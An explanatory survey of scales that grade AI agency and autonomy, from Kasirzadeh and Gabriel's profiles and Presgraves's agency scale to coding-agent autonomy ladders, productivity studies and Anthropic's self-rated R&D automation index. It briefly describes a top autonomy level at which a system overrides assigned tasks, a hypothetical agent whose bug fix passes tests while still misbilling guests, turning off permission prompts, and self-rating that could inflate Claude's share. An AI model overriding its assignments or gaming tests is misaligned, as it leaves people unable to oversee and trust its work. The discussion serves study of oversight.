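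Efficacy is an agent's ability to perceive and change its environment. The level of efficacy depends on how much the agent can change and on the kind of environment it works in. For example, a medical system that suggests diagnoses acts through a doctor, while one that gives treatment through connected devices acts directly.

| Impact within the environment | Simulated | Mediated by people | Physical |
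|---|---|---|---|
| Observation only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Constrained | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Intermediate | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Comprehensive | 3 | 4 | 5 |

Below the first row of the table, each step down or to the right adds one level. An agent that can take a few minor actions in the physical world is therefore rated level 3, the same as one that fully controls a simulation. This treats the two kinds of step as equal, although the paper gives no evidence that they are. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe the table as initial guidance and say its weightings may need adjusting for particular uses.

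The table also has no obvious column for the coding agent. In a mediated environment, a person must interpret or carry out whatever the system produces, while a physical environment contains tangible objects. An agent that deletes a company's live database overnight fits neither description, because it needs no human help and touches no tangible objects. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel have the same problem classifying Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They describe its environment as mainly mediated but add that it can affect the world more directly by operating software.

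### Generality as a matter of degree

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object to how Google DeepMind's matrix divides systems into narrow and general. They argue that generality comes in degrees, and that reasonably forecasting an agent's impact requires knowing how broad its abilities are. The matrix would class both the Go program AlphaGo and a self-driving car as narrow. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel put AlphaGo at level 1 of generality and a Waymo car at level 2, because driving combines several related tasks.

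Their scale also distinguishes between systems that the matrix would group together in its general column. A system that could do most kinds of human cognitive work would be at level 4, and one that could do all kinds at level 5.

Unlike the matrix, the generality levels do not specify how well a system must perform. Lassiter and Bent complain that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel never define what it means to "master" a task. An agent might count as broad if mastery meant 60% accuracy, but have mastered almost nothing if it meant 95%. Lassiter and Bent suggest borrowing from behavioural research, where mastery depends on the accuracy a learner reaches and how often the learner reaches it.

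### Two profiles side by side

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel profile four systems as examples. The two language models among them are now several generations old, so the profiles illustrate the method better than they describe current products.

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, without tools | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
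| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

AlphaGo chooses its moves without oversight, but people start the games and deal with technical problems. AlphaGo cannot affect anything outside the game. ChatGPT-3.5 influences the world only through the people who read its answers, and they have to check its facts. Claude can carry out long series of actions without direct supervision when it has tools.

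Reducing each profile to one number hides the differences between Claude and the Waymo car. The highest level in both profiles is 4, and the averages are 3.25 and 3.5. The full profiles show that the car works more independently and acts directly on the physical world but can only drive, while Claude needs more input and can work on many subjects.

Agents that differ on these dimensions need different safeguards. For highly autonomous agents, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest continuous monitoring and a way to override them. For agents that act in the physical world, they suggest impact assessments. They expect risks from an agent that can do many kinds of tasks to spread between sectors, so rules for a single industry could miss some of them. An agent with complex goals is harder to check, because its supervisors may be unable to judge whether a long plan served its purpose.

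A profile does not show which of the two systems is more agentic overall. Suppose someone adds up the levels, giving generality a weight of *w* and every other dimension a weight of 1. Claude scores 10 + 3*w* and the car scores 12 + 2*w*, so the car ranks first if *w* is below 2, they tie at 2, and Claude ranks first if *w* is higher. An economist studying job losses might give generality a high weight, while a motor insurer might give it a low one. Adding the levels also assumes that the steps between them are equal.

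Claude ranks above ChatGPT-3.5 under any weighting of the dimensions, because it scores at least as high on all of them and higher on three. Only three of the six possible pairs of systems have an order that doesn't depend on the weights. The order of AlphaGo and ChatGPT-3.5 does depend on them, because AlphaGo scores higher on autonomy and ChatGPT-3.5 scores higher on every other dimension.

A profile also applies only to a particular setup, because giving the same model a browser, a memory or access to a company's software can raise several of its levels. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel recommend reassessing agents regularly in each deployment, but do not specify how large a change should require a new profile.

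### The Autonomous Agency Scale

An agent can do well on most of these dimensions while working only on what people ask of it. *The Autonomous Agency Scale* (Presgraves, 2026) grades how far a system directs itself without instruction, the property that Shavit and colleagues set aside. Presgraves, an independent researcher, published this version in July 2026.

Presgraves argues that a system could reach the top of OpenAI's five-stage scale and still be a tool. The stage 5 description, AI that can do the work of an organization, supports this. Software that ran a taxi company could send a car when a customer booked one, pay the drivers at the end of each month and order a repair when an engine failed. Each action would have a set trigger, so the software would never have to decide for itself that something needed doing. A real company may also need someone to notice problems that nobody has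 reported, but OpenAI's description does not specify whether stage 5 includes this.

The scale covers seven dimensions: cognitive autonomy (thinking without a prompt), temporal persistence (keeping memory and identity across sessions), environmental agency (using tools and responding to surroundings), social agency (reaching out to people), creative agency (making original work), self-awareness, and goal formation. Each dimension gets one level for "active" periods, when a user has given the system something to do, and another for "ambient" periods, when the user is away.

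| Level | General meaning | Evidence in ambient periods |
|---|---|---|
| 0: Dormant | Does nothing without direct input | No activity |
| 1: Responsive | Reacts only to explicit triggers | Stores or queues material for the user to collect |
| 2: Conditioned | Follows preset rules or schedules | Produces a daily digest or does other scheduled work |
| 3: Contextual | Adapts to its surroundings within limits | Responds to an event in a way that depends on context |
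| 4: Self-directed | Starts actions from its internal state and sets its own subgoals | Stays active with no prompt, schedule or event |
| 5: Sovereign | Sets and revises its own goals and operating parameters | Must also stay active without triggers |

A rater looks for observable behaviour and does not need the source code. For goal formation, a system at level 3 adjusts its subgoals to reach an assigned objective. At level 4 it pursues long-term objectives of its own, and at level 5 it overrides assigned tasks that conflict with its purpose, so a high level is not necessarily desirable.

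To reach level 4 in ambient periods, a system must pass what Presgraves calls the Idle-Gap Test. The rater removes every prompt, schedule and outside event and checks whether the system still does anything that comes from its own internal state. If it does nothing, it can reach level 3 at most, however sophisticated its work was while the user was present.

Presgraves rated six systems and averaged the seven levels for each kind of period:

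| System | Active average | Ambient average | Activity while the user is away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airi, a companion system | 3.71 | 3.86 | Contacts the user and publishes creative work |
| Hermes Agent | 2.43 | 1.86 | Runs a nightly self-improvement cycle |
| Manus 1.6 Max | 2.43 | 0.71 | Runs tasks the user has scheduled |
| Claude Code, with Sonnet 4.6 | 2.29 | 0.57 | Runs tasks the user has scheduled |
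| Apple Siri | 1.71 | 0.29 | Little beyond indexing on the device |
| ChatGPT, with GPT-5.5 Pro | 1.57 | 0.86 | Does overnight research and scheduled tasks |

Hermes and Manus have the same level on all seven dimensions during active periods. They differ only in what they do while the user is away, which a scale based on assigned tasks would not measure. Presgraves warns that the averages assume equal steps and equal weights, and considers the separate levels more meaningful.

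Airi's ratings are the least reliable because Presgraves develops Airi. They draw on about eleven months of interaction with it, while the other five systems' ratings come from public documents and product behaviour as of May 2026. No second rater has checked any of the ratings. Presgraves discloses all this and calls the ratings provisional.

Airi's high ambient scores also depend on how a rater treats its internal timer. A timer that posts a quotation every hour counts as a schedule and earns level 2. Presgraves argues that Airi's timer only provides computing time, while what Airi does with that time comes from its internal state. A rater who rejected this distinction would cap the affected scores at 2. If all six of Airi's ambient 4s were capped, its average would fall to 2.14, not far above Hermes's.

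Presgraves rescored every system on 7 July, then raised Airi's ambient level for goal formation from 3 to 4 on 16 July because of features added in June. Before that change, Airi's active and ambient averages were both 3.71, so the finding that Airi is the only system with a higher average when its user is away depends on that one rating.

In active periods, Claude Code is rated level 4 for environmental agency because it edits files, runs code and coordinates other agents on its own. But level 4 requires a system to monitor its environment and act on it without task prompts, and Claude Code is then working on a task the user gave it. Presgraves acknowledges that assigning level 4 in active periods still relies partly on the rater's judgement.

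### Measuring the dimensions

Each dimension needs its own test, and the existing tests use different units. Lassiter and Bent's September 2026 survey collects these tests under Bent's five dimensions. A public website, the Agent Compendium, extends the list. An AI tool flags new papers for the site, and the research team reviews them.

One measure of autonomy in the survey is how often a supervisor has to step in. If an agent does ten jobs of 50 steps each and its supervisor intervenes five times, all in the same two jobs, the supervisor has intervened in 20% of jobs but only 1% of steps, so a report has to specify which figure it uses. Neither figure shows whether the supervisor intervened when necessary.

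Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest measuring goal complexity by the length of the plans an agent can carry out, compared with the time or steps a person would need. For efficacy, they suggest "empowerment", which measures how much an agent's actions can affect what it later senses. On their scale from 0 to 1, an agent below 0.33 has constrained impact and one at 0.67 or above has comprehensive impact. The scale covers only the rows of the efficacy table, so a rater would still have to judge the kind of environment. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel acknowledge that choosing and validating measures for every dimension is still a large task.

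Lassiter and Bent describe a test of self-direction, developed by Chiappetta and Mahari, that scores five aspects of intentional behaviour from 0 to 4. On volition, a system that acts only when prompted gets 0, and one that keeps directing itself in different settings gets 4. Presgraves's scale measures similar things but has a different top level, so a 4 on one scale is not equivalent to a 4 on the other.

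### Who has used the profiles

So far, researchers have mostly borrowed parts of these frameworks. Lassiter and Bent reprint Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's levels for autonomy, goal complexity and generality, but do not rate any agents with them. They also use Bent's five dimensions, but this is not independent support for that list, since Bent is an author of both papers. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), a review of 21 works, found the term "temporal coherence" only in Bent's, although other researchers discuss agents' memory under different names.

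Separating the dimensions also helps in experiments. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) adopts Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's definition of an agent and varies only the agent's autonomy. It holds efficacy, generality and goal complexity constant so that those properties would not affect how people assigned causality. It treats autonomy as continuous instead of using the six levels.

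Staufer and colleagues used several dimensions of agency as entry requirements for the 2025 AI Agent Index. An agent had to meet every agency criterion, including pursuing high-level objectives such as "make money", acting directly on its environment through tools, and being general enough. The dimensions did not need weights, because a high score on one could not make up for failing another. The criteria determine which agents the Index includes, without ranking them.

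## Scales for AI in software engineering

Software engineering has more of these scales than any other kind of work. Its tasks are done entirely on a computer, where an agent can access them, and a program can often check the resulting code by running it. The scales in this section describe how a programming team's work passes from people to AI, unlike the program-flow scales, which describe how a developer builds an agent.

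*Ways of Applying Artificial Intelligence in Software Engineering* (Feldt, de Oliveira Neto and Torkar, 2018) proposed one of the first scales in this field, AI-SEAL ("AI in Software Engineering Application Levels"), to help companies judge the risks of a new tool. AI-SEAL classifies a use of AI by the type of AI, the point where a team applies it and the level of automation. The point of application can be the development process (such as analysing test results), the product's source code, or the running software. For automation, AI-SEAL reuses Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels. At level 1 a person decides and acts alone, and at level 10 the computer decides what to do, does it, and decides whether to tell people.

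They argued that risk rises with the automation level and with the move from using AI in the development process to using it in running software, since both leave people less time to step in. A company new to a technology should therefore start with low automation in the development process. They conceded that for some tasks, giving an AI the final say might be safer than giving it to a person. Of the 15 workshop papers they classified, 12 applied AI only to the development process, and 11 were at level 4 or below, where a person still makes the final decision. One of those systems predicted how severe a bug was and left the team free to ignore the prediction.

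*Augmenting software engineering with AI* (2024) replaced the ten levels with five modelled on driving automation, from no AI support to an AI that works without the developer. In 2026, several programmers published their own scales, based mainly on what they had seen coding agents do.

### One bug fix at five stages

Suppose a hotel's booking site overcharges some of its guests. The code measures the hours between arrival and departure, divides by 24 and rounds up. When the clocks go back in autumn, a two-night stay lasts 49 hours, so the guest pays for three nights.

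To fix this, someone has to find the faulty line, change it, merge the change into the team's shared code and deploy it to the live site. Teams usually propose a change as a pull request, so a colleague can read it before the merge. An AI system could take over this work in five stages.

| Stage | What the AI does | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestion | Offers an ending as she retypes the line | Finds the fault, reads the line, merges and deploys |
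| Edit on request | Rewrites the calculation she points to | Finds the fault, reads the edit, merges and deploys |
| Finished change for review | Finds the cause from a bug report, fixes it, adds a test and opens a pull request | Reads the change, merges and deploys |
| Merge after automated tests | Does the same, and merges the change if the tests pass | Passes on the bug report and deploys the next release |
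| No reader | Notices odd bills, then makes and deploys the fix | Nothing, unless she later reads the log |

At the last two stages, whether guests are charged correctly depends on the tests. An agent might fix the bug by rounding down instead of up. The 49-hour stay would then be charged as two nights, and a test for the autumn clock change would pass. But a two-night stay over the spring clock change lasts only 47 hours, so the hotel would charge for one night. A careful reader of the code might notice this, but the tests would catch it only if they included a spring stay.

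### Shapiro's levels

In *The Five Levels*, published in January 2026, the entrepreneur Dan Shapiro wrote that he had seen dozens of companies struggle to use AI for writing code, and that each had moved through the same five tiers. The tiers reminded him of the levels that the US road safety agency set out for cars in 2013. The programmer Willison (2026) summarized the scale in a post also titled *The Five Levels* and pointed out that it has six levels if one counts level 0.

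| Level | What the AI does | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| 0: Spicy autocomplete | Completes code or supplies snippets to paste | Writes the software |
| 1: Coding intern | Writes unimportant snippets and routine code | Reviews all of it |
| 2: Junior developer | Works with her as a programming partner | Reviews every line |
| 3: Developer | Writes most of the code | Reviews code full-time |
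| 4: Engineering team | Does the work set out in the plans | Manages, and collaborates on specifications and plans |
| 5: Dark software factory | Turns specifications into software | Does not read the code |

The task grows at every level, from a line of code to a whole product. The amount of code a person reads also grows at first, since reading is the person's whole job at level 3, but it falls to zero by level 5. It is unclear from the summary of level 4 whether the manager still reads any code, so a bug fix that is merged after automated tests could belong at level 4 or 5.

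Shapiro knew a handful of people working at level 5, all in teams of fewer than five. Willison saw a demonstration by one such team, at the software company StrongDM, where nobody looks at the code the AI produces. The agents mostly test the software, simulate related systems and run demonstrations, while the people look for ways to help the agents prove that the software works. Willison found the results convincing, though a demonstration of a few months' work cannot show how the software will hold up over years of use.

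In *The Five Levels Are Gated by Verification, Not Intelligence*, Phoenix argues that a level belongs to a code repository, not to the developer or the model. On this view, the hotel could let an agent merge changes to date calculations without anyone reading them if the site's tests covered both clock changes. The same developer, using the same agent, should still read changes to untested parts of the site.

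### Yegge's ladder and Osmani's two axes

Programmer Steve Yegge published eight levels of AI use in early 2026 to accompany Gas Town, his open-source program for coordinating coding agents. Fowler (2026) lists them in *Fragments* and doubts that they are entirely accurate, but considers them a reasonable way to think about how people's use of AI differs.

| Level | How the developer works |
|---|---|
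| 1 | With little or no AI, perhaps code completion and an occasional question |
| 2 | With an agent in a side panel of her code editor, which asks permission to run tools |
| 3 | With the permission prompts turned off |
| 4 | With an agent that fills most of the editor, so she looks at code only to see what changed |
| 5 | With one agent on the command line, whose changes scroll past whether or not she reads them |
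| 6 | With three to five agents in parallel |
| 7 | With ten or more agents that she manages by hand |
| 8 | With a program she is building to coordinate them |

Level 3 of the ladder removes the permission prompts, levels 4 and 5 reduce how much code the developer reads, and levels 6 to 8 add agents. O'Reilly's *Steve Yegge Wants You to Stop Looking at Your Code*, an account of an interview, reports that Yegge sees level 5 as the main transition, because the developer closes her editor for good. He compared looking at code to parking in the middle of a Formula One race to inspect the engine.

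None of the eight levels specifies the size of the task or who may merge and deploy. Yegge described to Software Engineering Daily (2026) an arrangement in which one agent does a well-enough specified task, another reviews the code, and the change is merged if it passes the tests. That is close to the fourth stage of the bug fix. In the same interview, he said he was a month behind on code reviews for Beads, the tool his agents use to track tasks. He was sure its code was "garbage", although it worked and passed its tests.

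In *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, Osmani (2026) argues that Yegge's ladder is a good measure of how much a developer trusts one agent, but fails once the developer runs many. Suppose one developer manages ten agents and reads every change, while another runs a single agent whose work goes live unread. Counting agents puts the first developer at Yegge's level 7 and the second at level 5, even though the second developer's setup gives more reason to worry.

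Osmani, a software engineer, therefore separates "agency" from "orchestration". Agency is how far one agent goes before it returns to its user, which is closer to what Feng and colleagues call autonomy. Orchestration is how many agents are running and who coordinates them. The developer with ten agents is high on orchestration and low on agency, and the other developer is the reverse.

Osmani's own ladder combines his two axes, agency and orchestration, in one scale. At level 0 an agent only makes suggestions, and at level 1 it acts but asks before doing anything consequential. At level 2 it takes on a bounded task with defined completion criteria, and at level 3 it keeps working until it meets a measurable goal. At level 4 the work is divided among several agents. At level 5 an event, such as a new complaint about a hotel bill, triggers a manager agent that assigns the work, checks it and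 calls a person only for exceptions. The first four levels raise agency and the last two raise orchestration, so the ladder has no good place for a developer who closely supervises ten agents. Osmani accepts this simplification because orchestration begins only near the top.

He cares more about choosing the right level than reaching the highest one. He thinks a payment system with strong tests and an easy way to undo changes can support more autonomy than documentation that nobody can check against an agreed source. He also warns against "fleet cosplay", where dozens of agents run in parallel but a person still coordinates every dependency by hand. Yegge's level 7 comes close to that description, and the programmer Nuri found the gap between levels 7 and 8 wide enough to add five steps.

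Yegge's experience shows that the top level can be unstable. In an August 2026 post quoted by Willison (2026), he wrote that he had only used Gas Town to build itself, and that it broke down with Anthropic's Opus 4.7 model. The new model kept adjusting Gas Town instead of starting on real work. A developer can reach level 8 by building a coordinator, whether or not it delivers anything.

### Four kinds of authority

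*An Autonomy-Aware Metamodel for Human-AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (Hasan, Kulonen and colleagues, 2026) defines levels from AL0 to AL4 by what a participant has the authority to do. A metamodel is a general vocabulary for describing how a team works, and this one covers both people and AI agents. Epoch AI's levels also use the abbreviation AL, but with a different meaning.

| Level | Carry out a task | Split it into smaller tasks | Start new tasks | Change how the team works | Human decisions |
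|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL0: Passive tool | No | No | No | No | Always needed |
| AL1: Suggestive assistant | Suggestions only | No | No | No | Required |
| AL2: Delegated executor | Yes | No | No | No | Depend on the context |
| AL3: Proactive actor | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Required for critical matters |
| AL4: Autonomous orchestrator | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Oversight |

Changing how the team works includes adding participants, rearranging the workflow and altering its rules. An agent's level depends on the task, the context and the pattern of collaboration, so it can change even if the software doesn't. Hasan and colleagues illustrate this with a tool in which several agents draft and rank the requirements for a new program. The developer agent is at AL1 while another agent drafts the requirements, because it only comments on them. It rises to AL2 in the ranking stage, where it produces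 its own list that counts towards the result.

Separating the kinds of authority is useful because developers delegate some more than others. Osmani cites an Anthropic analysis of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, in which people made roughly 70% of the planning decisions and Claude did roughly 80% of the execution.

The levels are less precise than the four authorities they are based on. An agent that may split a task but not start a new one fits no level, because AL3 adds both powers at once. The paper is also inconsistent about which level covers an agent that notices the hotel's odd bills by itself. Its table gives AL3 full authority to start tasks, but its text limits AL3 to subtasks of assigned work and reserves new tasks for AL4.

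The four authorities exclude merging and deploying, which the metamodel handles through separate constraints, such as a rule that a person must approve each deployment. Without such a rule, an AL2 agent assigned to fix a bug, merge the change and deploy it could put code that no one has read on the live site. A manager who relied on the level alone might miss this risk.

The five stages of the bug fix fit the scales approximately as follows.

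| Stage of the bug fix | AI-SEAL automation level | Shapiro | Yegge | Osmani | Hasan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestion | 4 or 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | AL1 |
| Edit on request | 5 | 1 or 2 | 2 | 1 | AL2 |
| Finished change for review | 5 | 3 | 3 or higher | 2 | AL2, or AL3 if the agent splits the task |
| Merge after automated tests | 7 or higher | 4 or 5 | 5 or higher | 2 or 3 | AL2, or AL3 if the agent splits the task |
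| No reader | 7 to 10, depending on what people are told | 5 | Not covered | 5 | AL3 or AL4 |

AI-SEAL barely distinguishes the first three stages, because in each the computer proposes something and a person approves it, and the scale does not consider the size of the proposal. Hasan and colleagues' levels do not separate the third stage from the fourth, although people stop reading the code at the fourth.

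### Whether higher rungs deliver more work

Two large studies from 2026 measured how developers' output changed as they adopted more capable tools. Neither study assigned developers a level on these scales, but the tools correspond roughly to the first three stages of the bug fix.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026, covering 196,212 pull requests. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. Developers began using AI at different times, so the researchers could compare each developer's output before and after starting, and adjust for the change among colleagues whose AI use had stayed the same. If a developer went from 10 pull requests a month to 15 while those colleagues went from 10 to 12,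 the estimated gain from AI would be 25% (1.5 divided by 1.2).

The company approached its target in the tenth month. Output rose by about 12% when a developer first used AI and kept growing with use, doubling after roughly nine months. Under the strictest controls for company-wide changes, the gain was about 50%. Extra working days accounted for at most a fifth of the gain, and pull requests became larger. The gain barely appeared in the company's old code. Developers also chose when to adopt AI and how much to use it, so the exact effect is uncertain. He and colleagues regard the results as an upper bound for the industry, because the company was keen on AI and did not limit spending on the tools.

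By the end, AI had written about 90% of the pull requests. Each reviewer had about twice as many to handle as before, automated review covered more of them than human review did, and human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. Developers had to undo or repair merged changes no more often than before. That is reassuring only about faults that somebody notices. A bug that charges a hotel guest for one night instead of two, for example, might go unnoticed because the guest has little reason to complain.

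Pull requests made with AI in open-source projects often receive no explicit review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined repositories from 224 organizations and found that someone other than the author had formally reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no sign of AI use. For contributors who operate fleets of agents, the share was below 30%. Only about 50% of those contributors' pull requests were reviewed in early 2024, before such tools were in use, so the agents cannot explain the whole gap. *On Autopilot?* (2026) likewise found that most pull requests made by a person with AI help were closed without any explicit review.

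Merged code still has to go through further steps before people use it. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) traced output past that point by combining public records from the code-hosting site GitHub with Microsoft's data on AI use by more than 100,000 developers. They matched each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, because by the time of adoption many apparent non-users were using AI privately.

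Autocomplete raised the number of commits, which are small recorded changes to the code, by about 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the increase to 140%, and adding agents that work alone until they finish brought it to 180%. Relative to the previous level, the first addition raised commits by about 71% and the second by only 17%. The gains were also smaller for output closer to what users receive. With all three kinds of tool, developers wrote about 17 times as much code and opened 2.5 times as many pull requests, but contributed to only 1.5 times as many projects and published 1.3 times as many releases.

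Demirer and colleagues attribute this to the stages that still need people, such as reviewing code and preparing a release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, meaning that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. As a simplified illustration, let *X* be the code supplied, *H* the human effort and *Y* the finished output, with equal weights:

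*Y* = (½*X*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3)

If *X* and *H* both start at 1, doubling the code raises output by only 21%. Even an unlimited supply of code would raise output by no more than 26% unless people also did more work.

The researchers also checked four app marketplaces. New apps had become more common overall since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not increased in any of the four. Better apps may need longer to find users. The data also leave out software that companies build for their own use, where AI might be having a larger effect.

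These findings are strongest for the stages at which a person still approves the change. If review is the bottleneck, merging after automated tests might remove it and deliver much more software, or just more bad software. Neither study tested this separately, and a randomized trial has become harder to run. An earlier METR trial found that AI slowed experienced open-source developers by 19%. METR (2026) considers its newer experiment unreliable, partly because more developers refused to take part if they might have to work without AI. The experiment's measurements of time per task were also unreliable for developers who ran several agents at once.

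## Epoch AI's automation levels and Anthropic's use of them

In June 2026 Epoch AI, an organization that studies trends in AI, published a scale that gives a level to each task in AI research and development (R&D), the work a laboratory does to build and run its models. The scales for programmers give a level to a tool, a developer or a team instead. Because Epoch AI's scale rates tasks, one model can be at several levels at once, for example if it fixes code almost unaided while people still choose which experiments to run. Three months later, Anthropic used the scale to estimate how much of its own R&D its Claude models lead.

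### Epoch AI's six levels

Forecasts of when AI will automate AI research usually extend a trend in something easy to measure, such as computing power or the length of the tasks a model can finish. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) proposes tracking the research work directly. O\*NET is a database that breaks about 1,000 jobs in the United States economy into tasks, but these tasks are too broad for this purpose. For example, the first task listed for computer research scientists is to analyse problems and develop solutions "involving computer hardware and software", which covers almost everything an AI engineer does.

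Epoch AI's researchers therefore compiled more than sixty narrower tasks from published work and brainstorming. They split a task in two if AI would plausibly automate its parts at very different times. One group of tasks consists of watching training runs, catching problems and restoring faulty runs to normal.

They then rated, from 0 to 5, how far current AI automates each task. Anthropic calls these ratings Automation Levels, or AL0 to AL5. The last column uses the example of an imaginary engineer whose training run has started to fail.

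| Level | Epoch AI's definition | The failing training run |
|---|---|---|
| AL0: Not used | AI adds nothing | She reads the graphs and finds the fault herself |
| AL1: Marginal | AI is occasionally convenient for looking things up, brainstorming or polishing text, but does not change how the work is done or who does it | She asks a chatbot what an error message means |
| AL2: Assists | AI meaningfully speeds up or improves parts of the task, while the human "mostly drives and reviews everything" | The AI writes a script to plot the readings she wants to compare |
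| AL3: Collaborates | AI is "doing large chunks under close human direction", while the human "still makes calls and stitches things together" | The AI tests each cause she suggests, and she decides which is right and how to fix it |
| AL4: Leads | AI is "completing most of the task end to end from a high-level ask", while the human "supervises, course-corrects, and approves outputs" | She asks the AI to get the run working again, then checks its repair and approves it |
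| AL5: Autonomous | AI works end to end with "little or no human involvement" | The AI notices the fault and repairs the run while she is asleep |

A person directs the work at AL3 and supervises it at AL4, but the definitions leave room for disagreement about where the boundary lies. An engineer correcting the AI eight times in an afternoon could count as either close direction (AL3) or course-correction (AL4).

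Anthropic's version of AL5 also seems stricter than Epoch AI's. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes Anthropic's version as identifying a problem, working out what to do, and developing, testing and deploying a solution without human involvement. Epoch AI's wording allows a little involvement, so a repair that needed one click from an engineer might count as AL5 under Epoch AI's definition but AL4 under Anthropic's.

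Epoch AI calls its own ratings "quite subjective". It also warns that the list describes research as people do it now. For example, people write memos to tell colleagues what an experiment found, but AI systems might share results in another way, so they could automate research without automating memo writing. They might also make progress by a route that does not resemble current research, which the list would miss.

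### How Anthropic built its index

On 17 September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced three sets of figures. They cover how much of AI R&D is the work of AI, how well the company oversees its agents, and how it divides its computing power. The first set is the Anthropic R&D Automation Index, which the company describes as a prototype. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report on a Chinese technology news site, Anthropic built the index in four steps:

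1. It sampled internal work records from July 2026, including Slack messages and other documents, and drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from them.
2. It grouped these tasks into 542 nodes at different levels of detail, 378 of them at the finest level. The other 164 are presumably broader headings.
3. Claude investigated how people and AI carry out the tasks, and how much of the work AI does.
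4. A separate Claude model, acting as an evaluator, judged the automation level.

The 378 finest nodes each cover about 40 sampled tasks on average. They describe R&D in much more detail than Epoch AI's sixty or so tasks, and they are based on what Anthropic's staff and agents did rather than on what researchers thought to list. But work records underrepresent undocumented work. Every command an agent runs may be logged, while a researcher who decides over lunch to drop an experiment may write nothing down. The sample could therefore miss some of the decisions that people are least likely to hand over to AI.

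In August 2026, 26% of the measured work was at AL4, meaning that Claude led it. That share was under 1% in February. More than 90% of the work in August was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, reports that Anthropic's chart of the index goes back to August 2025.

The figure of over 90% includes the 26%, so at least 64% of the work was at AL3, with a person directing closely. Ghaffary's news article *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* says that Claude leads 26% and "also collaborates" with staff on about 90%, which could suggest two separate amounts. At AL4, a person still asks for the work and approves the result, so "leads" does not mean that Claude sets the direction of a quarter of Anthropic's research.

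### What counts as a quarter of the work

Anthropic had to weight each kind of work to combine hundreds of ratings into one percentage. Press reports of the index do not give the weights, which can affect the percentage more than the ratings do. Suppose a small laboratory does three kinds of work in a week.

| Work | Level | Tasks | Hours it would take people without AI | Computing time (chip-hours) |
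|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing bugs | AL4 | 60 | 60 | 10 |
| Designing experiments | AL2 | 30 | 240 | 90 |
| Running training jobs | AL3 | 10 | 100 | 900 |
| **Share at AL4** | | **60%** | **15%** | **1%** |

The laboratory could truthfully report that AI leads 60% of its work measured by tasks, 15% measured by hours or 1% measured by computing time. If training jobs were at AL4 and bug fixes at AL3, AI would instead lead 10% of the tasks, 25% of the hours and 90% of the computing time.

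Weighting by hours seems the most natural choice, but the result depends on the choice of hours. The table uses the hours the work would take without AI, which somebody has to estimate. The hours staff actually spend are easier to count, but they fall as AI takes over a task, so the task would count for less. If checking the AI's bug fixes takes 6 hours a week and everything else still takes 340, the share at AL4 is 6 out of 346, or less than 2%.

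An index weighted by computing power would also be biased, because it would give safety research little influence, whether people or AI did it. According to Anthropic's September figures, safety work used about 6% of the computing power that the company spent on AI R&D in the week of 13 to 20 July, and about 12% of the part that went to AI-driven R&D. In *AI is now building AI*, Raj reports Anthropic's caution that safety research can take a lot of time without needing as much computing power as training a frontier model.

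A single share also doesn't show which parts of the research AI leads. *ZGCM-1* (2026), a technical report on an open model for mathematics and search, rates its developers' work task by task on a scale from L1 to L5. At L4, AI plans, carries out and repeats work within goals that people set. Operational tasks such as running experiments and deploying the model reached L4, while designing the model's architecture and learning algorithms was at L2 and never went above L3. The report concludes that a single level would describe the whole workflow poorly. Anthropic's 26% could mean that Claude leads about a quarter of every kind of work, or that it leads most of the engineering and almost none of the design.

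### Claude's ratings of its own work

Anthropic supplied the index's records, the model that studied them and the model that rated them. A separate evaluator could counter Claude's tendency to favour its own findings, but it does not help with mistakes that both models would make. If the records show an agent completing an experiment but omit the conversation in which a researcher decided every step, both models might rate the work AL4 when the researcher would rate it AL3.

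Mistakes of this kind could change the headline figure considerably, because so much of the work is next to the boundary. If 70% of the work were really at AL3 and the evaluator rated a tenth of that as AL4, the mistake would add 7 percentage points to the share that Claude leads. Anthropic could estimate the error by having staff who know the work rate a random sample without seeing Claude's ratings. Using human raters would not remove the conflict of interest, though. In *ZGCM-1*, for example, the project's core contributors did the rating.

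Anthropic's interests don't clearly favor a high or a low figure. A high one might impress investors, and by November the company was preparing for what could be the largest initial public offering ever, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. A low one might reassure people who fear that laboratories are losing control of AI development, a risk Anthropic raised when it published the index.

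To address the lack of outside checks, Anthropic plans to bring in evaluators from several independent organizations. It says these evaluators will have access to systems and data comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams and will monitor key metrics such as these. According to Campbell, the company also thinks other laboratories could reproduce the index, with third parties validating the results. Comparing laboratories would require a shared way of counting work as well as a shared scale, because two companies with identical work could report very different shares if one counted tasks and the other counted hours.

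Until outsiders can check such figures, people who want to know how far AI research is automated largely have to rely on the companies. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes the evidence as almost entirely dependent on "patchy, voluntary releases". A self-rated index with a stated method is better than the occasional anecdote, but companies still choose whether to publish it.

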